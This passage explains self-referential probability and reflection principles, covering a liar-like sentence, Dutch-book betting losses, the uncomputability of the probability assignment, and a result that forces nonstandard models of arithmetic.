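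These probabilities are coherent, meaning that every theorem of the underlying theory has probability 1, every sentence the theory refutes has probability 0, and P(A) always equals P(A and B) + P(A and not B). They also satisfy a reflection principle. For any sentence A and any fractions a and b, if P(A) is strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(A) is strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

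Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1/2", a version of the liar. If P(G) were less than 1/2, the reflection principle would give G probability 1, because G is the statement that P(G) is less than 1/2. If P(G) were greater than 1/2, the principle would give G probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The system assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501", and to every narrower range around 1/2. But it assigns probability 1/2 to "P(G) is less than 1/2", although that statement is false. It is not certain that P(G) is exactly 1/2, because that certainty would bring back the paradox.

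Someone who used these probabilities as betting odds could lose money. They would consider 50 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if G is true. But G is false, because P(G) is not less than 1/2, and anyone who knows this can sell them the ticket at a sure profit. Campbell-Moore (2016) suggests in *Self-referential probability* that people should not bet according to their degrees of belief in such cases.

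Even a sentence with probability 1 can be false, so MIRI is too generous in describing the result as apparently the first definition of truth that is expressive enough for reflective reasoning. Let M again be the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent with "M stops" as an extra axiom. The construction also works for this extended theory and gives "M stops" probability 1, although M never stops. P is as reliable as the theory behind it, and need not match the facts on questions the theory leaves undecided.

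If the theory is consistent and can verify finite runs of programs, no program can calculate P even to within 1/4. If one could, we could use it to guess whether another program outputs "yes" or "no", by estimating the probability of "it outputs 'yes'" and checking whether the estimate is above 1/2. Aaronson showed that such a guesser is impossible.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a later paper, shows a further limit using a sentence S that is equivalent to "P(S) is less than 1". If P(S) were less than 1, the reflection principle would give S probability 1, so P(S) must be 1. The system therefore assigns probability 1 to "P(S) is less than 1". By reflection, it does the same for "P(S) is greater than 0.9", "P(S) is greater than 0.99", and so on. A number below 1 but above all of these would differ from 1 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n, which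 is possible only if there are nonstandard numbers. The system therefore gives probability 0 to every set of theories in which the whole numbers are just the ordinary ones.

The reflection principle also describes the system from outside. The system can assign probability 1 to its own coherence, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that it must assign probability 0 to the conjunction of its coherence and a reflection principle stated inside its language.
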